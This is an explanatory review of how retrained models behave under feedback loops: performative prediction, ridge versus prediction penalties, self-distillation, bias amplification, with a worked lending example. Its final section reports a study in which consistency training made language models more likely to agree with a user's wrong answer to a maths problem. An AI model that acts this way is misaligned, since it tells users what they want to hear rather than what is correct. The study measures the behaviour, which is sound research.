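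In the overparameterised case, positive feedback on core features raises the best penalty when the noise variance is low and lowers it when the noise variance is high. The effect reverses at a noise variance of about half the signal variance when there are many more features than examples, and at about 0.32 when there are twice as many features as examples.

The adjustments are small for weak feedback. Take twice as many features as examples again, with hardly any correlation between core and spurious features. Raising b̄ from 0 to 0.2 moves the best λ from 0.040 to about 0.063 when the noise variance is 0.04, and from 0.490 to about 0.477 when it is 0.49. (These values are not comparable with the lender's, because Cyffers and colleagues scale the penalty differently in this case.)

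They explain the reversal informally by comparing the penalty to a prior belief that the weights are small. With more noise, the model stays closer to this prior, so feedback should shift the penalty less. This explains why the shift would be smaller, but not why it would change direction.

Their error formula suggests a fuller explanation. Positive feedback makes the outcomes depend more strongly on the features, which increases the error from having too few examples. A heavier penalty reduces that error. But feedback also increases weights that shrinkage has made too small, and a heavier penalty weakens this benefit because it shrinks the deployed weights that produce the feedback. The first effect is larger when there is little noise, and the second is larger when there is a lot.

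### Which data the model is tested on

A lender that tests its model on current loans would reach a different conclusion from one that tests it on loans unaffected by any model. The table gives the lender's excess error at the fixed point for λ = 0.1 and b = 0.

| Test data | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current loans, affected by the model | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Loans with no model deployed | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.272 |
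| No model deployed, features independent | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.440 |

As c rises, the model looks better on current loans but gets worse by both of the other tests. The lender's own rates make postcode a better predictor of current loans, so the lender would see the model's error fall even as the model relied more on postcode.

If the lender chose λ by cross-validation with ample data, it would get a value near zero even when feedback has inflated the weight on income stability. This is because cross-validation tests the model on current loans, which an unpenalised model at its fixed point predicts as well as the noise allows. To use Cyffers and colleagues' formula instead, the lender would need to estimate b, which it can't do from the model's fit to current data alone.

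Cyffers and colleagues test on data with no model deployed to avoid rewarding a model for biases it has itself reinforced, and to discourage reliance on spurious features. The test only partly achieves the second aim. In the last row of the table, the error at c = 0.5 is 0.030 while the features remain correlated and 0.180 once they are independent.

They also analyse tests on the shifted data for the overparameterised case and find that positive feedback increases the error there. With twice as many features as examples, a noise variance of 0.49 and the best penalty for each test, raising b̄ from 0 to 0.2 lowers the error on the original distribution from 0.705 to about 0.693, but raises the error on the shifted distribution from 0.705 to about 0.776. Positive feedback brings the shrunken weights closer to the original true weights, but it also enlarges the signal in the new outcomes, and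 the shrunken model misses part of that larger signal. Positive feedback on spurious features moves both errors in the same directions, with the effects again reduced by the factor ρ².

Positive feedback on core features also raises the best penalty, however noisy the outcomes are, when there are at least twice as many features as examples and the model is tested on the shifted distribution.

Kabra and Patel use another standard. They look for the model with the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself induce. Retraining may not find this model. Suppose an outcome has a mean of 1 + 0.5θ and a standard deviation of 1 + 0.2θ, where θ is the deployed prediction. Retraining settles at θ = 2, which equals the mean it induces, and the expected squared error there is 1.96. At θ = 1.03 the error is 1.69, because a lower prediction makes the outcome less variable.

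Kabra and Patel prove that retraining with a suitable ridge penalty, 0.47 in this example, converges to the better prediction. But to calculate that penalty, the learner has to know how the mean and the variance respond to the model. The penalty helps here by steering the outcomes rather than by recovering the original relation between features and outcome.

The right test distribution depends on the purpose of the test. Cyffers and colleagues warn that testing on the original distribution can ignore real changes in society, while testing on the shifted one can give a model a better score for making the population less diverse and easier to predict. The original distribution is more informative than current loans for judging reliance on postcode, and data in which the correlation has also changed are more informative still.

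### Experiments with simulated feedback

Cyffers and colleagues tested their predictions on real datasets, but they simulated the feedback because they knew of no dataset that records it. They split each dataset at random into five parts and kept the fifth as the test set. They trained a model on the first part, altered the outcomes in the second according to that model's weights, trained a new model on the altered data, and continued in this way for four rounds.

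One dataset contains 20,640 house-price records with eight features. The simulated feedback acted on three of these (median income, average number of bedrooms and average occupancy), following the method of *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Pydi and colleagues, 2024). The other dataset contains 20,427 records of law students from the Law School Admission Council (LSAC). The researchers predicted students' grades from 22 features and applied feedback to about half of them, chosen at random. In both experiments, they gave every affected feature the same feedback strength and varied the average strength from 0 to 0.2.

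With 4,000 training examples per round, the best penalty increased in proportion to the average feedback on both datasets, and the error at that penalty also increased, as the theory predicts for ample data. With 100 law students per round, stronger feedback lowered both the best penalty and the error, as the theory predicts for noisy, overparameterised problems. This second agreement is encouraging but not a strict test, because the theorem assumes more features than examples, and here there were 22 features and 100 examples.

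The researchers found no numerical evidence that c mattered and suggest that noise in the data may hide its effect. This is weak evidence that feedback on spurious features is harmless, because the feedback was at most 0.2 on average, the researchers measured error rather than reliance, and the test data kept the original correlations. The paper's list of affected law-school features also does not mark any of them as spurious. To do that with real data, the researchers would have needed an independent way of knowing which features had no effect on grades.

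They repeated the experiments with other regularisers. With lasso and 4,000 examples, the best penalty again rose or stayed level as the feedback became stronger. With lasso and 100 examples, it hardly changed, perhaps because lasso adds or drops whole features and the data had only 22. Combining lasso and ridge gave results between the two. Dropout improved the house-price predictions only when feedback was strong. On the small law-school samples, the paper reports that the best dropout rate rose with feedback. It compares this to ridge, but the best ridge penalty fell in the same setting. The conclusion that regularisation should follow the strength of the feedback is therefore clearest for large samples.

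The last experiment used a neural network to predict which loan applicants would default. Its simulated feedback, taken from *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), changes the applicants' features instead of their outcomes. An applicant whom the previous model would probably reject may copy some features from another applicant. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) describes the procedure as resampling. The simulation draws an applicant, keeps them with a probability equal to their chance of acceptance, and otherwise draws again.

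Cyffers and colleagues ran this process until it converged, using several penalties and feedback strengths. They report that feedback sharply reduced the network's accuracy, that a ridge penalty prevented part of this drop, and that the best penalty increased with the strength of the feedback. This suggests that a penalty can also help outside linear regression and with a different kind of feedback.

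The last of these findings is in some doubt because Cyffers and colleagues describe larger values of δ as stronger feedback, whereas the 2023 paper, whose code they built on, states the opposite. Unless they reversed the definition, the best penalty would have decreased as feedback became stronger. The experiment also does not measure whether the network relied on a spurious feature. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* uses a version of the simulation that assumes the features applicants can change are independent of those they cannot, so a changeable feature could not stand in for a fixed core feature the way postcode stands in for income stability.

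## Does retraining return to the real signal?

When the lender uses a ridge penalty, retraining settles on a model that relies more on postcode than the first model did. Other theoretical work, however, gives conditions under which retraining settles, and conditions under which it settles on the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the deployed model.

### When retraining settles

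Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. Such a model need not exist. In the 1950s, the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon studied a similar problem, whether a public forecast could come true despite people's reactions to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that these economists showed that some forecast between 0 and 1 must come true if the outcome also lies in that range and changes continuously with the forecast. Without continuity, there may be no such forecast. For example, if a road jams (outcome 1) whenever the forecast is below ½ and stays clear (outcome 0) otherwise, no forecast comes true, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

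The condition that Perdomo and colleagues give for convergence involves three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the weights change by some amount, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that amount. (The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.)
- L limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change.
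- γ is the smallest curvature of the loss as the weights vary.

If the deployed weights change by 1, the data move by at most ε, so the slope of the loss changes by at most εL. If the loss has curvature of at least γ, the best weights then move by at most εL/γ. When ε is below γ/L, this bound is less than 1, so each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and retraining converges to a single stable model.

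Retraining may never settle if the loss has no curvature. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is proportional to the outcome times the weight, the outcome is ε times the deployed weight, and the weight must lie between −1 and 1. Retraining then makes the weight jump between −1 and 1 however small ε is, unless it starts exactly at 0.

A penalty on squared weights adds curvature to the training loss. If the lender used only income stability, the next weight would be (1 + b × old weight)/(1 + λ). With b = 1.5 and no penalty, the gap between two models' weights would grow by half in each round. With λ = 1, the gap would shrink by a quarter in each round, and the weight would settle at 2.

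Perdomo and colleagues prove that a penalty can make retraining converge when ε is below 1. Their L covers how the slope changes with both the data and the weights, and a penalty increases how much it changes with the weights. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the theorem with an L that covers only changes in the data, so a penalty doesn't affect it. In this version, a strong enough penalty makes retraining converge for any ε, as long as L and ε stay bounded.

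Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using 18,357 real credit records. Applicants responded to each model by changing three of their ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, but their chance of default stayed the same. Retraining a logistic regression with a ridge penalty converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. The theory guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.03, and only one of the values they tested was that small. When they took a single gradient step per round instead of refitting fully, none of the values met the corresponding condition, but retraining still converged for the smaller ones.

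*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the condition on ε by changing what the learner deploys. The learner retrains repeatedly, then picks at random among the resulting models. Farina and Perdomo prove that this random mixture approaches stability with finite samples, without assuming anything about how the data respond.

None of these results shows which features a stable model uses. The ridge lender's retraining converges whenever b and c are both below 1 in absolute value, and when b = 0 and c = 0.9, it converges to a weight of 0.647 on postcode.

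### Outcomes with a stable signal

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, which Moritz Hardt published in July 2026, is about where retraining settles. Hardt assumes that the average outcome for a person with features x is

α f*(x) + β h(x)

where f* is the stable signal, α is its strength (above zero), h is the deployed model's prediction and β is the strength of the feedback. His example is a video platform. The stable signal might be a video's quality, and feedback arises because the platform displays a video more prominently if it predicts a long watch time. For the lender, this assumption means that b and c are both equal to β.

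The learner minimises the average of

(f(x) − y)² + δ f(x)²

so δ penalises large predictions. If the model can represent any function, it can choose the best prediction for each x separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + δ) f(x) = the average outcome at x, so the next model is

f_{t+1} = (α f* + β f_t) / (1 + δ)

At a fixed point f_{t+1} and f_t are equal, which gives

f = α f* / (1 + δ − β)

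This fixed point is a multiple of the stable signal. Each round multiplies the model's distance from it by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from any starting model if |β| < 1 + δ. For positive feedback, δ > β − 1 is enough. For example, with α = 1 and β = 3, predictions would roughly triple each round without a penalty. With δ = 3, the distance shrinks by a quarter each round, and the predictions settle at exactly f*.

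Retraining works here because every new dataset contains the stable signal at full strength, while the first model's influence shrinks each round. Hardt's main example is a platform where clicks depend 90% on the model's ranking and 10% on quality. If that means α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, retraining works without a penalty. The predictions settle at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 times the stable signal, and any initial error halves about every seven rounds.

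The size of the predictions is less reliable than their direction. With α = 1 and β = 0.9, unpenalised predictions settle at ten times the stable signal. The lender would then rank applicants correctly but spread their interest rates far too widely. Setting δ equal to β would give the right size, but the lender would have to know β.

Retraining can also return to the real signal when deployment changes who applies, because the best prediction for one kind of borrower does not depend on how many borrowers of other kinds apply. But this requires the lender to keep seeing outcomes for every kind of borrower. If it refuses everyone from certain postcodes, it gets no new data that could correct its predictions for them.

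Hardt extends the same recursion to yes-or-no outcomes such as default, if the model is trained with the logistic loss and no penalty, and the feedback acts on the log-odds. The paper proves all of these results under stated assumptions and has no experiments.

### When only the ranking matters

A platform that only ranks items can rescale its model after each round instead of penalising it. In Hardt's normalised version, the learner divides each new model by its overall size before deploying it, so the average squared prediction is always 1. The model's direction can still be wrong, and Hardt measures this error by the angle φ between the model and the stable signal. If the predictions average zero, the cosine of φ is their correlation with the signal.

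For any positive α and any β of zero or more, Hardt proves that after t rounds

tan(φ_t/2) ≤ (β/(α + β))^t × tan(φ_0/2)

unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction to the signal. With 10% quality and 90% model influence, the factor is 0.9 per round. Starting at a right angle to the signal, the bound on the angle is about 38 degrees after 10 rounds and 11 degrees after 22. The bound is close to the truth here, since the exact angle after 10 rounds is 37 degrees.

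When features are correlated, a model can be at a small angle to the real signal and still rely heavily on the spurious feature. Suppose the lender starts with a model that uses only postcode. At ρ = 0.9, this model is already within 26 degrees of income stability. After 10 rounds it is within about 9 degrees, and its correlation with income stability is 0.99, but its weights are 0.66 on income stability and 0.36 on postcode. The weight on postcode doesn't fall below 0.05 until round 29, which would take 29 years if the lender retrained once a year.

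### Penalising predictions and penalising weights

Hardt and Cyffers and colleagues both retrain with a squared penalty, and Hardt calls his ℓ2 regularisation, which is usually another name for ridge. But his penalty applies to the predictions, while theirs applies to the weights. For the lender's two features, the penalties are

predictions: δ(w_c² + w_s² + 2ρ w_c w_s)

weights: λ(w_c² + w_s²)

Changing the weights from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 halves the penalty on weights. At ρ = 0.9, the same change reduces the penalty on predictions by only 5%, because the two models make nearly the same predictions. This reduction does not shift weight onto postcode, because splitting the weight also increases the squared error.

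The equations for the best weights show why. With feedback described by the matrix D, they are

predictions: (1 + δ)Σ θ_new = Σ(θ* + Dθ_old)

weights: (Σ + λI) θ_new = Σ(θ* + Dθ_old)

In the first equation, Σ appears on both sides and cancels, so the penalty divides every weight by 1 + δ. In the second it doesn't cancel, which is why ridge moves weight onto postcode. (The two penalties agree if the features are uncorrelated and have variance one.)

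Suppose feedback acts only on postcode. With a prediction penalty of δ = 0.1, the lender's weights settle at 0.909 on income stability and 0 on postcode for every feedback strength c between −1 and 1. With a ridge penalty of the same size and c = 0.9, they settle at 0.856 on income stability and 0.647 on postcode. Under both penalties, the first model's influence gradually fades, but only the ridge penalty puts new weight on postcode in every round.

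If the lender's model already relies on postcode, a prediction penalty makes that reliance fade faster. The next table shows the weight on postcode when the lender starts at the ridge fixed point for c = 0.9 and then either keeps the ridge penalty or changes it.

| Penalty after the change | Start | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
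| None | 0.647 | 0.582 | 0.382 | 0.226 |
| Predictions, δ = 0.1 | 0.647 | 0.529 | 0.237 | 0.087 |
| Predictions, δ = 1 | 0.647 | 0.291 | 0.012 | 0.000 |

Penalising predictions is equivalent to ridge on whitened features, which Holstege and colleagues recommend for a single round of training. It also resembles the squared-output penalty that Puli and colleagues add to the logistic loss.

### What the prediction penalty cannot fix

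Practitioners usually choose ridge because they have limited data, and a prediction penalty helps much less with that. Apart from a constant, Hardt's objective is

(1 + δ)(f(x) − y/(1 + δ))²

which is ordinary squared error with every outcome divided by 1 + δ. If least squares gives erratic weights, the penalised weights are just as erratic relative to their size. With 20 loans and a noise variance of 1, a penalty of δ = 0.1 reduces the standard deviation of the weight on postcode only from 0.51 to 0.47. The penalty does stop some of this noise from building up under feedback. With 20 new loans per round and c = 0.9, the long-run standard deviation falls from 1.18 to 0.81, but that is still nearly as large as the correct weight on income stability.

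When a model has more weights than examples, the training algorithm itself still tends towards small weights. In the earlier example of the lender with a single loan, gradient descent from zero gave weights of 0.55 and 0.50. With δ = 0.1 they become 0.50 and 0.45, and the model relies on postcode as much as before in relative terms.

Hardt also analyses a learner that takes one gradient step per deployment, each on one new example. It converges to the same fixed point if the steps shrink suitably and the features are bounded and vary enough in every direction. For the lender, convergence would be slow along the difference between the two scores, as it was with early stopping. With δ = 0.1 and both feedback strengths at 0.5, the weight on postcode rises to 0.67 on the average path from zero, then declines. It doesn't fall below 0.05 until t = 47, which is about twice as long as it takes without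 feedback or a penalty.

### Uneven feedback

Hardt's basic result assumes that every borrower's outcome responds to the prediction equally strongly. In practice, borrowers with few savings may be less able to absorb a high interest rate. If the feedback β(x) depends on the borrower's features and s(x) is the stable part of the outcome, the fixed point becomes

f(x) = s(x) / (1 + δ − β(x))

As Hardt notes, this need not point along the stable signal, because different borrowers' predictions are scaled by different amounts.

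Suppose β(x) is 0.8 in badly scored postcodes and 0.2 in well-scored ones, and the stable part, x_c, is the borrower's income stability. Even with plenty of data and no penalty on weights, the prediction settles at 5x_c in badly scored postcodes and 1.25x_c in the others, so the model now relies on postcode. It also gets the ranking wrong. A borrower with an income stability of 0.3 in a badly scored postcode gets a prediction of 1.5, higher than the 1.25 for a borrower with an income stability of 1 in a well-scored postcode.

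A larger prediction penalty reduces this distortion. At δ = 1, the multiples are 0.83 and 0.56, and at δ = 9 they are 0.109 and 0.102. The lender could then scale the small predictions back up to a useful size for ranking. But if it used the enlarged predictions to set interest rates, it would also enlarge the feedback.

The normalised version has this problem because it rescales the model before every deployment. Hardt's general theorem for this version requires feedback to leave the signal's direction unchanged and to keep all perpendicular directions perpendicular to it. To guarantee convergence at a steady rate, the theorem also requires feedback in the perpendicular directions to be weaker than α plus the feedback along the signal.

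The lender can violate these conditions even with the numbers from Hardt's illustration. Suppose the stable signal is income stability, with strength 0.1, and feedback of 0.9 acts only on the postcode part of the prediction. Without rescaling, any weight on postcode shrinks by 10% per round. With rescaling, the lender at first multiplies both weights by about ten before each deployment, because the weight on income stability is only 0.1, so a small positive weight on postcode grows about ninefold per round. The deployed weights settle at 0.11 on income stability and 0.90 on postcode. This case is extreme, since borrowers respond to a single interest rate and not to its separate parts, but it shows that the 90% result depends on which part of the prediction the feedback acts on.

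### Recovering the stable signal from past models

When feedback is uniform, the lender can in principle estimate it from three consecutive models. Subtracting one round's update from the next gives

f_{t+2} − f_{t+1} = (β/(1 + δ)) × (f_{t+1} − f_t)

so the ratio of successive changes, multiplied by 1 + δ, is β. For example, suppose the weight on income stability goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5 without a penalty. The changes are 1 and 0.5, so β is 0.5. The lender can then subtract the feedback from the last update and find that the stable weight is 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

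This calculation assumes that nothing else changes between rounds. If an economic recovery raised the stable weight from 1 to 1.2 before the second update, the weights would be 0, 1 and 1.7. The lender would estimate β as 0.7 and expect the weight to settle at 3.3, but it would settle at 2.4. Sampling noise would cause similar errors, since the calculation uses small differences between fitted models.

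The method also works only while retraining is still changing the model. Once retraining has settled, a weight of 1.25 on income stability could mean a stable weight of 1.25 with no feedback or a stable weight of 1 with feedback of 0.2. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a more general result. If a model always gives the same prediction for the same features, data from that model alone cannot separate the effect of the features from the effect of the prediction without further assumptions, even if the lender recorded every prediction.

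Randomly varying interest rates would separate the two effects, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that lending regulations are an obstacle. Another possibility is to compare borrowers just above and just below a loan-grade cut-off. If they are otherwise similar but pay different rates, the jump in repayment at the cut-off shows the effect of the rate. It can also help if the deployed model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcomes. If the direct relation between income stability and repayment is a straight line but the lender's predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in repayment must come from the predictions.

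Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census income data with simulated feedback. They trained a second model to predict outcomes from both the features and the first model's recorded predictions, then tested it under a different deployed model. The second model transferred well when one of these conditions held, but when none did, it was less accurate with the recorded predictions than without them.

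### A stable signal can be spurious

Even if retraining recovers the stable signal exactly, that signal may include a spurious feature. Hardt defines "stable" as independent of the deployed model. A correlation that isn't causal therefore counts as stable if it existed before the lender deployed a model and the lender's rates don't affect it.

In the examples so far, the lender measured income stability perfectly, so the stable signal put no weight on postcode. If the lender instead measures income stability with an independent error of variance 0.1, postcode becomes informative, as in Lim and colleagues' analysis. At ρ = 0.9, the best prediction with no model deployed has weights of 0.655 on measured income stability and 0.310 on postcode. Under uniform feedback, Hardt's retraining converges to a multiple of this prediction, so the ratio of the postcode weight to the income stability weight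 settles at 0.47 for any feedback strength and prediction penalty at which retraining converges. If the lender did not record income stability, the stable signal would be 0.9 times the postcode score.

Data collection can also make a spurious feature stable. The pneumonia model that recognised the metal token in X-ray images would keep finding the same pattern if developers retrained it on new images from the same hospitals, because neither the position of the token nor the rate of disease at each hospital depends on the model.

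## What happens when a model is retrained on its own labels?

A lender may fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants with its model's predictions, then train the next model on those labels. If it also uses a ridge penalty, the penalty distorts the labels a little more with each retraining.

### Self-distillation

In the simplest case, the model labels everybody. Suppose the lender fits a ridge model to real loans, replaces every repayment score with the model's prediction, fits a new model with the same λ, and repeats. Researchers call this self-distillation. With ample data, each round gives

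new weights = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Σ × old weights

Retraining a model on its own labels follows the earlier equation for performative feedback, with both feedback strengths equal to 1 and no stable signal. Each round multiplies the model's weight on each principal component by the ridge factor s/(s + λ), where s is the component's variance. At ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.95 for the sum of the lender's two scores and 0.5 for their difference.

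| Model | w_c | w_s | w_s / w_c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (real labels) | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.326 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.491 | 0.366 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.403 | 0.371 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.299 | 1.00 |

The second model has the same ratio of weights as a single ridge fit with λ = 0.32, and the third has the same ratio as a fit with λ = 0.92. By the fifth model, the ratio exceeds ρ, which no ridge fit on real labels can reach. If the lender approves applicants with above-average predictions, the first model makes the wrong decision for 3% of all applicants and the tenth for 7%. If the two scores became independent, the first model would be wrong for 10% and the tenth for 25%.

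*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) proves a more general version of this result. It covers models that fit a nonlinear function to a fixed training set, with a squared penalty on the function. The labels can be split into independent patterns, and a round of retraining with penalty strength c multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue d by d/(d + c). Patterns with small eigenvalues shrink fastest, so the model uses fewer and fewer patterns.

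Mobahi and colleagues' penalty changes between rounds, unlike the lender's. In each round, they choose the function with the smallest penalty whose average squared error on the current labels is at most ε. The labels shrink from round to round, so an error of ε becomes larger relative to them, and the bounds on c rise. Eventually, predicting zero everywhere keeps the error within ε. For example, if the labels have a root mean square of 1, ε is 0.01 and all the eigenvalues are equal, the root mean square falls by 0.1 per round and the model predicts zero after about ten rounds. They conclude that a few rounds can reduce overfitting, while further rounds make the model underfit. They report that neural networks behaved consistently with this.

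Whether the surviving patterns are spurious depends on which features have the most variance, so it does not follow from their theorem alone. Suppose loan officers wrote the first labels, and two uncorrelated features contributed equally to them: a spurious feature with variance 10 and a core feature with variance 1. At λ = 0.5, each round multiplies the spurious contribution by 0.95 and the core contribution by 0.67. The spurious contribution is 1.43 times as large as the core one after one round and 5.95 times as large after five. If the variances were swapped, the core contribution would be 5.95 times as large as the spurious one after five rounds, so self-distillation would reduce the model's reliance on the spurious feature.

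The lender might record each prediction as "repaid" or "defaulted". If the features are Gaussian and the first labels are also yes-or-no, the ratios in the table stay the same. However, the labels no longer shrink towards zero, so the lender would not see predictions bunching together as a warning sign.

### Mixing in fresh labels

Usually a model writes only some of the labels. Let p be the share of labels in each round that come from real outcomes, with the latest model writing the rest. A direction with variance s then settles at

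s / (s + λ/p)

times its true value. Retraining on this mixture therefore ends at the same weights as one ridge fit on real labels with a penalty of λ/p. If half the labels are fresh, the penalty in effect doubles. In the example with variances of 10 and 1, the ratio of the contributions settles at 1.82 instead of growing without limit.

When half the labels are fresh, the lender's model gives its two correlated scores weights of 0.62 for income stability and 0.29 for postcode, a postcode-to-income ratio of 0.46. With 10% fresh labels, the effective penalty is 1 and the ratio is 0.76. These ratios match those for performative feedback of 0.5 and 0.9, because part of the relation that the new model learns comes from the old model, both in performative feedback and in retraining on the model's own labels.

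Without a penalty, any fixed share of fresh labels is enough for retraining to recover the truth. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proves this for language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the preceding text. Hardt assumes unlimited data and a model that exactly reproduces the probabilities in its training text. If a share p of that text is real and the latest model generated the rest, each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the model's probabilities and the real ones by 1 − p.

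Suppose that after "the nurse said that", real text continues with "she" 60% of the time, but the first model gives "she" a probability of 80%. If half of each new training set is real text and the previous model generates the rest, the probability falls to 70%, 65% and then 62.5%. With only 10% real text, the gap between the model's probability and 60% takes about seven rounds to halve. With no real text, the probability stays at 80%, whereas in self-distillation with a penalty the model keeps changing even without new information.

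The gap also closes if the share of real text falls over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original size. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, and at least half the gap remains forever.

### Keeping old data

Developers often add new text to a growing pool and train on all of it. Hardt shows that recovery is then slower. If each round adds r units of real text and g units of generated text, the gap shrinks in proportion to

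t^(−r/(r + g))

which is polynomial in the number of rounds t, whereas discarding old data gives a geometric decline. The pool grows, so the same amount of new real text makes up a smaller and smaller part of it. The result assumes that real and generated text cover the same mixture of contexts.

Whether the developer keeps or discards old data makes a large difference when little of the new text is real. Suppose the initial pool is the same size as one round's additions and 10% of each addition is real. After ten rounds, 81% of the original gap remains if the developer keeps old data, compared with 35% if the developer discards it. The gap takes about 1,500 rounds to halve in the first case and seven in the second.

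Keeping old data can also be useful, because it slows the spread of a new bias. With a ridge penalty, keeping and discarding old data both lead to the weights for a penalty of λ/p, but keeping it makes the approach slower. Suppose the lender starts with real labels and 10% of the labels it adds are fresh. After ten rounds, the ratio of the postcode weight to the income stability weight rises from 0.31 to 0.77 if the lender discards old data, and to 0.61 if it keeps everything. Keeping old data therefore makes the influence of the first labels last longer, which helps the lender if those labels were sound and hurts it if they were biased.

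### Limiting bias amplification

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a growing pool of training data to which models can add new errors. In its example of an image-tagging service, some users tag their own photographs, others accept the service's tags, and the developer later trains the next model on both. Each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model, while the kinds of photographs stay the same. Given a measure of bias, such as the share of people labelled as female, the paper defines amplification as the difference between the model's bias and the bias in the original human labels.

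Suppose a dataset has photographs of twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two jobs. A classifier that maximises accuracy labels everyone a nurse. Adding its labels to the next training set raises the share labelled "nurse" above two-thirds. A model that instead labels a random two-thirds of the photographs "nurse" is less accurate but leaves the share unchanged.

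Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated with error δ if the average bias of its predictions stays within δ of the bias in its training labels, however those labels are distributed. They prove that the amplification then never exceeds

((m + k)/m) × δ

provided that δ does not grow as the dataset does. The reason is simple in the long run. If the amplification settles at B, the model's labels bring the bias in the training data to a level k/(m + k) × B above the original. The next model can add at most δ, so B is at most k/(m + k) × B + δ, which rearranges to the bound. With 80% of new labels from the model, the limit is 5δ, and with 50% it is 2δ.

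Calibration limits how much the feedback loop adds to a bias, but it does not remove a bias already in the human labels. Ridge regression can also violate calibration repeatedly. For example, the lender's model halves the part of the labels that separates income stability from postcode in each round.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on three tasks. The first used synthetic images based on CIFAR-10, half of which were of dogs. They started with 50,000 correctly labelled examples, which counted as human-labelled, and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. The share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new examples, and by 0.3 points when it labelled 50%. Overall accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively because the dataset was growing, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the rise in "dog" predictions.

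The second task was to describe what people in photographs were doing and who they were. For activities where 60% to 80% of the labels were female (70% on average), the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of retraining, this rose to 97% when 80% of the labels were model-written, and to 95% when half were. Most of the bias therefore came from training the first model, and feedback added another five to seven percentage points.

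In activities where most people were labelled male, the models came to predict "male" more often. This would happen if they relied increasingly on the activity to guess a person's gender, but the experiment does not establish that they did, because the researchers did not change the activity while keeping the person the same. The bound did not help here either, because with a starting error of 20 points, even the lower limit was 70% + 2 × 20%, or 110%.

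For the third task, Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. The model generated 80% of the new completions. They compared sampling from the more likely words with beam search, which searches for the most probable sentence. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in a completion had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Toxicity did not rise with either method, and with beam search it fell from 14.5% to 11.5%.

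Under beam search, quotation marks increased by more than the predicted limit. This does not contradict the theorem, because the researchers estimated δ from the first model alone. The true δ has to cover every possible set of labels, so it could be larger.

Training the language model for five times as long made it nearly memorise its training data. Models that fit every training label can reproduce the proportions in those labels even without random sampling. With beam search, the longer training reduced the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. Less regularisation thus reduced amplification, as it does for the lender. However, the model became much worse at predicting new text, and its perplexity rose from 32 to 599.

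### A language model and a spurious cue

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, test a spurious feature more directly. They study consistency training, which trains a model to give consistent answers across different samples or versions of a prompt. In one experiment, the model had to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They kept only positive reviews that mentioned ambience and negative reviews that did not, so a model could predict the sentiment from whether the review mentioned ambience.

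The researchers fine-tuned language models on 2,019 of the filtered reviews. Each model then labelled other reviews, and the researchers fine-tuned it again on those labels. To measure how much the models relied on mentions of ambience, they counted how often the ratings followed the mention instead of the sentiment in 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern. Before the models trained on their own labels, this happened in 40.3% of these reviews on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points across runs. Some of these ratings may have been ordinary mistakes.

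The table gives the change after one round for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In the last row, for comparison, the model labelled each review with its most likely answer.

| How the model was made consistent | Runs in which reliance fell | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the most confident of three answers | 28% | +2.2 |
| Let another model choose among three answers | 61% | −3.9 |
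| Keep answers that agree across formats | 36% | +2.5 |
| Revise a draft answer | 48% | +0.1 |
| Attach the model's own score to its answer | 60% | −2.7 |
| Match internal activations with and without a cue | 30% | +9.5 |
| Match outputs with and without a cue | 70% | −13.2 |
| No selection | 40% | +1.2 |

Reliance on the ambience cue fell in about half the runs (86 of 173) across the seven consistency methods, including runs with some larger models. No method had a statistically significant tendency in either direction. In the same study, however, these methods usually made models more likely to agree with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

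The change varied widely between runs. For the five methods that produce new labels, its standard deviation was between 8 and 12 points. With about 25 runs per method, the experiment could probably have detected an average change of five or six points, but not one of two points. It also stopped after one round of self-labelling, and the ridge example shows that small changes can accumulate.

The choice of reviews may explain part of the result. The models apparently labelled reviews from the other half of the filtered set, where ambience and sentiment still agreed. A model could label most of these correctly using either cue, so its labels would give little information about which cue to use.

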